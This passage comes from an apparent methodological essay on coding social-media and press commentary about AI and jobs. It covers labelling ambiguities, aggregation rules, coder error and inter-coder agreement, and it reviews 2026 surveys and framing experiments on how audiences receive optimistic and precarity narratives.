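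In *Will AI destroy jobs or create jobs?*, Ingram quotes a scenario in which AI ruins the incomes of white-collar workers and then the mortgage market. Ingram then asks, "Is the hysteria overdone?" and cites a magazine's argument that it is. A program that counted gloomy words would mostly measure the tone of the quoted scenario, not Ingram's own. Ingram answers the title question with "Yes" in the post's full title, which suggests both outcomes and so doesn't help a coder who may choose only one label.

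Some complaints are about an employer rather than the technology, as in this invented example: "The new model is superb, and our managers used it as an excuse to cancel every pay rise." A coder judging the author's attitude to AI should mark it favourable, while one judging the effect on work should mark it as precarity without displacement. Both labels are correct, so a codebook has to specify the target of each judgment.

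Finally, one sentence can contain both packages. In *Post-AI Jobs Will Go to a Tiny Sliver*, Miessler (2026) wrote that the new jobs "are real, but they're only for the top 1-5%". He wrote this on 26 May 2026, during the week in which Bose collected posts. Miessler accepts the prediction of a job explosion, which he attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen and others, and disagrees only about who will get the jobs. He therefore expresses the optimistic package about the number of jobs and the precarity package about their distribution. A coder who had to pick one package would have to decide which of these questions matters more, and could not determine that from the post.

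### Difficulties across posts

Before labelling a person, researchers need to decide which posts to include. Bose retrieved up to 100 recent posts per account and kept those with words related to AI or layoffs, which yielded 96 posts. Removing reposts and off-topic messages left 59, of which 36 came from capital accounts and 23 from labour accounts. That is an average of about three posts for each of the twenty people.

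News reports are a borderline case. In the newsletter of 8 March 2026, Evans (2026) wrote that a company borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI was apparently planning layoffs, perhaps in the tens of thousands, "to free up more cash". The item concerns AI and lost jobs, but in it Evans does not say whether the layoffs are justified. If a codebook counts every report of layoffs as precarity, an analyst who summarises the week's news will look more pessimistic whenever companies announce more cuts, even if the analyst's opinions stay the same.

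People also change their minds, and an average over a long period can hide this. If someone writes ten hopeful posts in January and ten worried ones in June, 50 percent of the posts for the half-year are hopeful, which describes neither month. A short period avoids this but contains few posts, and one news event may dominate them. Suleyman would get one label based on his February forecast and a different one based on the retreat that the press reported in June.

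The last difficulty is labelling people by reputation. Bose chose the twenty accounts for their "known public positions" and reports checking the tone of their recent posts by hand before collection. But Bose does not say which posts these were, how many there were for each person, or what happened when they conflicted. Bose later checked 50 of the collected posts at random and found the reposts and the shortened text, but does not report how many posts matched their account's label.

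A commentator's reputation may rest on years of statements, which gives it an advantage over a week of posts. It is a reasonable basis for studying who gets attention, for example executives compared with journalists, but researchers go wrong when they treat it as a measurement of what those people said. Bose's definitions combine the speaker's position with the content. The capital label describes optimistic content but also, in Bose's words, "the economic position from which these narratives typically originate". An executive who warns of layoffs and a journalist who looks forward to new jobs would therefore each match only part of that label's definition.

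### Four hard cases from 2026

The most widely read example of a mixed text is by Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, who is not in Bose's sample. His February 2026 essay has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. In the version Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), he compares the moment to the weeks before Covid-19 spread around the world. He writes that no job done on a computer "is safe in the medium term", and that retraining offers less protection than in the past because AI keeps improving at whatever people retrain for.

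Most of the rest is advice to pay for a good model, try it on real work, experiment for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful with debt. A later paragraph begins "Your dreams just got a lot closer" and describes how people without technical skills or money can now build an app or write a book.

The label depends on which part of the frame a coder uses. Shumer's diagnosis, displacement, belongs to the precarity package, but his main response, faster adoption, belongs to the optimistic one. In the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, warnings of a threat usually came with calls for regulation, but Shumer's column contains no proposal for government. Comparing the lengths of the sections doesn't determine the label either, because the advice section is several times as long as the section on job loss, but Shumer says he spent most of the advice section "talking about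 threats".

Readers also emphasised different parts. According to Wikipedia, Shumer said on CNBC that his core message was advice to workers to start using AI. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing he got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) objected to the essay's tone and called it irresponsible. The best label is "both". Coders should record the diagnosis and the response separately and note which version they read, because Fortune's version was shortened from the one on Shumer's own site.

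Evans is a harder case for Bose's method, because he is on the labour list. About six months after ChatGPT's release, Evans reviewed two centuries of automation in *AI and the automation of work* and concluded that "over time the total number of jobs doesn't go down". He explained this with the Jevons paradox, a standard argument of the optimistic package. Typewriters and adding machines, for example, made clerks far more productive, and companies hired more clerks. In the later essay on job exposure, he writes that exposure to automation "might mean more work, not less".

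Some passages fit the precarity framing. Evans acknowledges "frictional pain and dislocation" when old jobs disappear, and he takes seriously the objection that this wave may arrive faster than earlier ones. In the later essay, he recalls that Uber made expensive taxi licences, and the loans secured on them, worthless. He also says that the internet barely changed what makes a good journalist but destroyed much of the business that paid journalists' salaries, so a job can be at risk even if AI cannot do it.

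Evans also thinks that forecasts for a particular field will be right only by luck, which puts him closer to the doubters than to either package. A coder who read these two essays could defend labelling him "optimistic", "both" or "neither". "Precarity" is the hardest label to justify, and a change of mind would not explain it, because Evans made much the same argument in both essays.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, is on the capital list. In March 2026 he posted a chart of American occupations that a language model had scored from 0 to 10 for exposure to AI. Jobs paying more than $100,000 a year averaged 6.7, and those paying less than $35,000 averaged 3.4 (Ma, 2026, *An OpenAI cofounder 'vibe coded' an analysis*). Many people predicted doom for white-collar workers in response. Karpathy soon took the chart down and wrote that readers had "wildly misinterpreted"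 it, but he did not answer Fortune's questions about how to read it correctly.

The scoring instructions partly explain the confusion. In *US Job Market Visualizer*, Karpathy asked the model how much AI would "reshape" each occupation, which covered both tasks that AI takes over and productivity gains that leave fewer workers needed. A high score could therefore mean that an occupation will shrink or survive in a different form. Software developers score 9, but Karpathy adds that demand for software "could easily grow as each developer becomes more productive". A coder who saw only the chart might choose precarity, while one who also read this caveat would more likely choose "both" or "neither". The coder's task is to label what Karpathy asserts, not the alarm among his readers.

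David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, is on the labour list as a "developer and critic". Yet in *Promoting AI agents*, Hansson (2026) wrote that he was "ready to give the current crop of AI agents a promotion" and urged other programmers to try them. He said that anyone expecting all professional programmers to lose their jobs within minutes would be disappointed. He was undecided about the longer term and saw "real uncertainty about where all this will leave the profession". Overall, the post's dominant tone is closer to optimism than to precarity.

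Hansson does not fit the labour group by economic position either, since he co-owns the software company 37signals and has invested in start-ups. His views on programming have also changed, though not necessarily his views on employment. In January he recalled saying on a podcast the previous summer that he preferred to finish his own thoughts when writing code. By June, Russell (2026), in *On Rails*, presented him as having reversed his commitment to writing code by hand and as regarding serious attention to AI as a professional duty.

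These three members of Bose's sample were chosen because they looked difficult to label, so they cannot be used to estimate how many of the twenty labels are wrong. The three may also sound different on X than in their longer writing. Other researchers could check the labels if they had a list of the posts behind each one.

### Adding posts up

Suppose coders read 12 of one commentator's posts about work and label 4 as optimistic, 3 as precarity, 3 as both and 2 as neither. The researchers need a rule to turn these labels into one dominant tone, and the usual rules give different results.

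To apply a rule that weights posts by popularity, the example also needs like counts. One precarity post received 2,000 likes and the other two received 100 each. The optimistic posts received 100 each, the mixed posts 150 each and the remaining two posts 50 each, which brings the total for all the posts to 3,150. The last column of the table shows the result if a second coder judges one optimistic post to be ironic and relabels it as precarity.

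| Rule | Calculation | Dominant tone | After relabelling one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most common label wins | 4 optimistic, 3 precarity, 3 both, 2 neither | Optimistic | Precarity, 4 to 3 |
| Majority: a label needs more than half of all posts | Largest share is 4 of 12, or 33% | None | None |
| Any mention: mixed posts count for both sides | Optimistic claims in 7 posts, precarity claims in 6 | Optimistic | Precarity, 7 to 6 |
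| Likes: each post counts as often as people liked it | Precarity posts have 2,200 of 3,150 likes, or 70% | Precarity | Precarity, 73% |

Relabelling one joke reverses the result under two of the four rules. If the second coder had relabelled the post as "both" instead, that category would have led with four posts, and the any-mention count would have been tied at seven.

The majority rule is stable here because it assigns no dominant tone, which is a fair description of someone whose posts are so mixed. Counting any mention keeps the most information if researchers report both counts. But it treats a passing concession as equal to a whole post on the subject, so coders may also want to record which package is central.

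Weighting posts by likes describes what the commentator's audience noticed, which may be useful in a study of influence. It would be a mistake in a study like Bose's, because likes would help to choose the label and then serve as the outcome. In the example, one popular worried post would put the commentator in the labour group and then raise that group's average.

Any single label for a person also misdescribes some of their posts. If researchers classify the author in the example as optimistic by plurality, they count all 12 posts as optimistic in the comparison, although only 4 are purely optimistic and 3 express the opposite view. Labelling each post separately avoids this.

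### What coder error does to a share

Coding mistakes do not simply cancel out. Suppose 60 percent of a commentator's posts about work are truly optimistic. A coder recognises 80 percent of the optimistic posts, a rate called sensitivity, and correctly rejects 80 percent of the others, a rate called specificity. The coder then labels as optimistic

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56

or 56 percent of the posts. The first term is the optimistic posts the coder finds, and the second is the other posts the coder wrongly adds. Equal error rates pull any share towards 50 percent, so they make commentators look more balanced than they are. Unequal rates can do other damage. If the coder rejected 95 percent of the other posts, the result would be 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50, and a commentator with a clear leaning would appear to have none.

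With few posts, chance adds to the problem. Bose's account study contained 35 labour posts from all accounts together. For 35 posts by one person and an observed share of 0.56, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 35) ≈ 0.56 ± 0.16

or 40 to 72 percent. The interval includes 50 percent, so the researchers could not tell whether optimism or its absence prevailed. It also assumes that posts are independent, which is generous when several of them respond to the same day's news.

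Researchers who know the error rates can correct the share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives (0.56 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.60, which is correct. But dividing by 0.60 also widens the interval, to between about 33 and 87 percent. The correction removes the bias only if the error rates for this commentator resemble those in the sample used to estimate them. A coder who labels plain announcements accurately may do much worse with someone who jokes a lot.

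More posts would narrow the interval. At an observed share of 56 percent, about 263 posts are needed for the interval to just exclude 50 percent. A coder who made no mistakes would observe 60 percent and need only about 93 posts, so error of this size nearly triples the number needed. Few people write 263 posts about AI and work in a short time. Bose's search of up to 100 recent posts from each of twenty accounts found fewer than five per account on average, and some of those were off-topic. Researchers could cover several years instead, but the commentator may well have changed position in that time.

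### How often people agree

Experience with similar tasks suggests that an accuracy of 80 percent is realistic, even for careful readers. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied online discussions of political, climate and economic reforms, in which each speaking turn lasted up to 45 seconds. Four graduate students independently labelled 40 randomly chosen statements as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the proposal under discussion. All four agreed on 15 of the 40 statements (37.5 percent). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.558, below the 0.67 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions.

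This is far better than guessing, since four people picking among three labels at random would all agree on only 1 statement in 27. It is close to the agreement expected from four independent coders who were each correct 80 percent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The comparison is rough, because some statements may have no correct answer and coders may make mistakes on the same ones. In one respect, the task was easier than labelling posts about AI and work, because everyone knew which proposal the speaker was discussing.

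Goyal and colleagues conclude that researchers should average over many statements instead of relying on single ones. Averaging reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it does not remove the bias in the example above, where the share would settle at 56 percent however many posts the coder read.

Posts about AI itself can produce even lower agreement. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, collected 3,789 Reddit posts and had two people label the same 100, with any number of labels allowed per post:

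| Label | Cohen's kappa between the two people |
|---|---|
| Discusses cheating or academic integrity | 0.58 |
| AI helps learning | 0.51 |
| Excitement or hope | 0.47 |
| Fear or anxiety | 0.42 |
| AI harms learning | 0.42 |
| AI has the potential to help | 0.24 |
| Average of the ten labels with a reported figure | 0.42 |

Agreement is lowest for posts that speculate that AI could help under certain conditions. This matters for discussions of work because many hopeful claims about it, such as David Autor's about middle-class jobs, are also conditional. The figures come from two coders and one sample, but they suggest that coders might agree on plain praise of AI but disagree about much of the optimistic package.

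Allowing several labels also showed a pattern that a single scale would have hidden. Posts from the teachers' forum were more likely than those from student forums to mention benefits for learning (32.2 against 12.8 percent) and also to mention harm (55.2 against 39.7 percent). The teachers talked more about learning, and nearly half of the student posts contained neither claim. These percentages come from a language model that applied the same guide to all the posts, so those for the less reliable labels should be read with caution.

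Clear rules can help annotators agree. In Koyama and colleagues' study of Reddit posts about data centres, two people with engineering backgrounds discussed a first batch of posts and settled on three rules. They then labelled 300 posts as for, against or neutral, with a kappa of 0.786. The subject may have been easier to label, so the agreement may not be due to the rules alone.

One of those rules also shows how coders can agree more without measuring opinion better. It counted posts reporting the rejection of a data centre as "against", even if the author had only shared the news. A similar rule for work would label Evans's newsletter item about layoffs as precarity. Two coders could then agree on that label every time, even though it wouldn't measure Evans's view.

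### A procedure that would do better

A more reliable study of commentators could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose people and dates first.** The researchers write down how they select people, for example by occupation and number of followers, and which months they will cover. They do not use anyone's reputation for optimism or pessimism.
2. **Collect complete originals.** They save the full text of every original post about AI and work, with its images, linked text and the message it answers. A thread counts as one unit. Reposts and quotations without comment go into a separate file.
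3. **Hide the author.** Coders do not see names, profiles or numbers of likes. Some authors will remain recognisable, so coders note when they think they know who wrote a post.
4. **Allow several labels.** At least two people independently record what each post predicts for work, whether the author welcomes it, who gets the blame and what response the author wants. They may choose "both", "neither" or "unclear", and they mark suspected irony.
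5. **Test the rules on new posts.** Coders settle disagreements in a trial batch, revise the codebook and then measure agreement on posts they have not discussed. The researchers report it for each label, because a good average can hide a poor result for conditional optimism.
6. **Report shares instead of a verdict.** For each period, they give the share of posts containing each package, with a confidence interval. They name a dominant tone only if its lead is larger than chance and plausible coding errors could explain.

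A language model can do part of the coding in step 4, as long as people check a random sample of its labels for each commentator.

If all 12 invented posts dated from May 2026, their author's entry would list optimistic claims in 7 of 12 posts (58 percent, interval 32 to 81), precarity claims in 6 of 12 (50 percent, interval 25 to 75), and no dominant tone.

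## How audiences receive the two packages

Opinion surveys and experiments give better evidence of what readers believe than labels on commentators' posts, which describe only the posts. They suggest that many people accept claims from both packages, as respondents did in the Belgian survey by Dries and colleagues.

### Growth without jobs

Three American surveys from 2026 asked about AI and jobs in different ways. Axios and the polling company CivicScience started a monthly opinion index, whose first results appear in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) asked its panel of American adults about the country's future. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers about their own jobs in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper.

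| | Question | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Axios–CivicScience** | Six measures, including whether AI will speed up economic growth and whether it will "create more jobs" | Over 7,300 US adults, online, 1–26 October 2026 | Net +10 for growth, −30.4 for jobs |
| **Pew** | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years? | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June 2026 | 71% fewer, 5% more, 10% not much difference, 14% not sure |
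| **Hartley and colleagues** | How likely are you to lose your job to generative AI in the next two years (0–100%)? | US workers, all of them asked only in March 2026 | Average of 20% |

The Axios figures are the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. Growth was the only one of the six measures with a positive balance, and the overall index was 41.8 out of 100.

These two balances imply that many people judge growth and jobs differently. If each positive answer scores 1, each negative answer −1 and anything else 0, the average is 0.10 for growth and −0.304 for jobs, a difference of 0.404. One person's two scores can differ by at most 2, so at least 0.404 / 2, or about 20 percent of respondents, were more positive about growth than about jobs, provided the same people answered both questions. The "jobless boom" they expect combines the growth of the optimistic package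 with the job losses of the precarity package.

People also view AI's effect on tasks differently from its effect on jobs. In most of the nine countries covered by YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, majorities expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Yet AI's effect on everyday work tasks was among the things respondents viewed most favourably.

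Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Pessimism about jobs prevailed, as the title of Pew's report indicates (Lippert and colleagues, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). According to Pew figures listed by the Russian news site APN, 76 percent of people in Australia and South Korea expected job losses, as did 71 percent in the United States and 60 percent in France. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected gains than losses (27 against 26 percent).

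People who accept one part of the precarity package do not always accept the others either. In the United States, 71 percent expected fewer jobs and 46 percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Assuming again that the same people answered both questions, at least 25 percent expected fewer jobs without predicting a wider gap.

Questions about AI in general get different answers. Gallup also surveyed 37 countries and found more optimism than concern overall, though Western countries were very worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Both results can be true, because someone can look forward to better medicine and still expect fewer jobs. Pew's general question lets people choose a mixed answer, and across its 37 countries a median of 41 percent said they were equally excited and concerned about AI, while 37 percent were mainly concerned.

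Even surveys about jobs can produce conflicting results. Pew found the most pessimism in rich countries, but in a survey described in The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, net concern about job losses was +61 in the Philippines and −44 in Sweden. One possible reason is that people can expect job losses without worrying about them. A Swede, for example, may expect AI to eliminate jobs but count on unemployment benefits and retraining.

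There is also evidence that some people hold a fairly complete negative package. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they thought AI would affect the economy, then used latent class analysis to sort them into groups with similar patterns of answers. A significant portion believed that AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills rather than complement them. These beliefs followed party lines and predicted a preference for policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt. For this group, the diagnosis and the response do go together, much as they did in the parliamentary speeches.

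### A one-in-five chance

The average of 20 percent in the survey by Hartley and colleagues describes most workers poorly because their answers varied widely. Among people who do not use AI at work, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, as did 40 percent of those who do use it. Since about half of all workers gave such low answers, the other half must have put their risk at 35 to 40 percent on average for the overall average to reach 20 percent.

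The full study had 25,146 respondents in six waves, but the first wave omitted this question and the next four included it only for people who used AI at work. Only the March 2026 wave has answers from non-users, who gave an average of 18 percent, compared with 25 percent for users.

The paper also exaggerates how unusual these fears are. Its conclusion states that 20 percent slightly exceeds the two-year rate of job loss from all causes. Earlier, however, it gives 16 percent as the rate for *one* year. If workers faced that risk evenly in both years, the two-year rate would be

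1 − 0.84² ≈ 0.29

or 29 percent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some people lose jobs repeatedly, but it is likely to be above 20 percent.

To compare fears with events, Hartley and colleagues tested whether job postings and layoffs changed more after ChatGPT's release in occupations more exposed to AI. They found no statistically significant effect in their main analysis. Where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, postings fell by an estimated 2.7 percent, with an equally large standard error. The share of employed people who became unemployed each month, normally about 1.1 percent, rose by an estimated 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12.

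This is good evidence against mass displacement up to 2025, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. The confidence interval for the monthly change in unemployment includes increases of up to 0.37 points, which would add up to about 9 points over two years. When the researchers measured exposure with Anthropic's data on actual AI use, postings fell by a statistically significant 11 percent. They distrust that result because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI. A method that compares occupations also cannot detect a decline that affects all of them equally.

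The job postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025, while workers surveyed in March 2026 were forecasting up to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues write that the fears "are not borne out", but acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are wrong or early. In an S&P Global survey, larger firms increasingly expected AI to reduce employment on balance, while small and medium-sized firms still expected it to have a positive effect.

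Workers may also be more worried about others than about themselves. In surveys in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. A study that reports only one of these figures will make the public look alarmed or calm.

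### Why survey answers are not framing effects

None of these results can establish that pessimistic coverage causes pessimism about jobs, because the surveys did not record which articles or posts people had seen.

The closest the surveys come to measuring exposure to the two framings is Pew's question about how much people have heard or read about AI, but a person who has heard "a lot" may have heard Altman's reassurances or Amodei's warnings. According to The News International, Moira Fagan, who co-wrote the Pew report, said that people in richer countries have heard more about AI and that greater awareness goes with a stronger expectation of job loss. The pattern has exceptions. More than half of people in France and Britain said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 48 percent in the United States, yet Americans were more pessimistic about jobs.

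Opinion and coverage can also share a cause. When a large employer announces layoffs and credits AI, newspapers report it and the employees tell their friends. Both coverage and opinion become gloomier, even if those friends never read the newspapers. Opinion can also influence coverage, since worried people look for news about layoffs and editors notice what they click on.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Among those aged 65 and over, it rose from 58 to 63 percent. Young adults' expectations may have changed because they saw more alarming posts, but also because they had more trouble finding a first job or watched AI do their coursework.

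Hartley and colleagues think direct experience with AI best explains workers' fears. Each additional ten hours of weekly AI use was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk of losing one's job, even among people in similar occupations. Among AI users with below-median fear, 48.5 percent used it for writing, compared with 33.9 percent of those with above-median fear, who were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics. Workers may well learn what AI can replace by using it. But people who use AI for many hours probably also read more about it, and some may use it so much because they are afraid of falling behind.

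### Fear, information and blame

Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning messages to participants, so any systematic difference between the groups afterwards must come from the message. However, reading a single text in a survey only weakly approximates following months of news.

In *Automation and the future of work*, Jeffrey (2021) tested two parts of the precarity package in a pre-registered experiment with 2,500 people in Britain. Making people feel more vulnerable to automation either left their support for redistribution unchanged or reduced it. Support rose when people also read that the rich benefit from automation at workers' expense, an argument meant to make the resulting inequality seem unfair. This effect was stronger among more educated respondents.

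In Entman's terms, presenting the problem alone did not change which remedy people wanted, but adding a moral judgment did. A newspaper study that puts "AI will take jobs" and "owners are taking your share" in one category therefore combines messages that had different effects on British readers.

Warning people about their own jobs had little political effect in the United States either. In *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022), researchers told randomly chosen people how exposed their jobs were to technology, then asked them to choose between hypothetical candidates with different priorities. The information did not appear to change which issues people wanted candidates to prioritise, but it made Republicans, and independents in less exposed jobs, slightly more supportive of Republican candidates.

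Not every study finds such weak effects. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh report that workers' perceived risk of losing their jobs to automation affects their policy preferences and their intentions at work.

Average effects can also hide opposite reactions. If half the participants become 6 points more supportive of a policy and half become 6 points less supportive, the average effect is zero. Arntz and colleagues gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market. The information reduced their concerns, but its effect on their policy preferences depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups moved in opposite directions.

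Politicians can blame the same threat on different groups, such as foreigners or shareholders. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) examine how support for candidates relates to populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric about workplace technology. They note that the question of who gains and loses from technology has been less politicised than other economic shocks, but that parties have growing incentives to claim the issue.

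### One article about robots

In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) report the experiment closest to ordinary news reading. They recruited 1,151 people from an online panel, chosen to match the German working population in age and gender. Each person read one of six invented newspaper articles about robots that work beside people in factories. The article was either positive or negative, and it concerned job security, workers' autonomy or physical safety. Every version had a headline, three to five sentences and the same picture.

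The topics therefore included both displacement and precarity. The positive and negative versions differed in their claims, not just their wording. For instance, serious injuries would fall by 30 percent in one article and rise by 30 percent in another.

Readers noticed the difference and found the negative articles much more frightening. But their views of working with robots in general differed only a little. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the scale, and Cohen's d calculated from the published means and standard deviations:

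| | After a positive article | After a negative article | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the robots | 64.8 | 62.8 | 0.11 |
| Overall value of the robots | 60.0 | 56.8 | 0.16 |
| "Perceived risks" | 61.4 | 55.8 | 0.31 |

The last row seems to be mislabeled. Brauner and colleagues write that people perceived more risk after a negative article, but the numbers show the reverse. They also describe the scale as the inverse of perceived safety, so the scores probably measure safety. If so, people felt less safe after a negative article, as one would expect.

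The same confusion affects one of the paper's main conclusions. In a regression for readers of negative articles, Brauner and colleagues found an interaction between risks and benefits, and concluded that people who saw more risk gave less weight to the benefits. But the published coefficient for risk is negative and its t-statistic is positive, when both should have the same sign. Someone seems to have changed the coefficient's sign so that it described risk instead of safety, but not changed the sign of the interaction to match. If so, people who saw more risk gave *more* weight to the benefits.

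People who had just read that robots threaten jobs, autonomy or safety rated the benefits of robots only 2 points lower than people who had read good news, and the topic made no significant difference to that rating. If readers treated the two accounts as rivals, an article about harm should have made them much more doubtful about the benefits. Most readers seem instead to have added the warning to what they already thought about robots' usefulness. The study had no group that read a neutral article, so it is unclear whether the good news, the bad news or both produced the gap. It also measured reactions to factory robots within a single survey, and readers might react more strongly to a chatbot that threatens their own office jobs.

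### Both packages at once

People often meet the two packages together in public debate, as readers of Reuters' report on Altman did. But Brauner and colleagues showed each person only one side, and Jeffrey's rhetoric added blame to a threat without offering an optimistic reply. Some experiments on automation come closer to real debate by describing drawbacks and benefits in the same hypothetical scenario. However, they list winners and losers neutrally rather than presenting two speakers who each try to persuade the reader. None of the experiments described here set the full optimistic and precarity packages against each other.

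A suitable experiment would have four groups. One would read an optimistic article about AI and work, one a precarity article, one both articles in random order, and one something unrelated. Everyone would then separately rate several claims, such as that AI raises productivity, that it creates enough jobs, and that employers keep the gains.

Suppose that in the group that read something unrelated, 60 percent believe AI raises productivity and 40 percent believe employers will keep the gains. If the precarity article raises the share who expect employers to keep the gains to 50 percent and leaves belief in higher productivity at 60, readers have accepted the warning and still believe the promise. If belief in higher productivity falls to 45 percent, they have treated the packages as rivals, at least on productivity. The group that read both articles would show whether the second article adds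 to the effect of the first or cancels it, returning people to their earlier beliefs.
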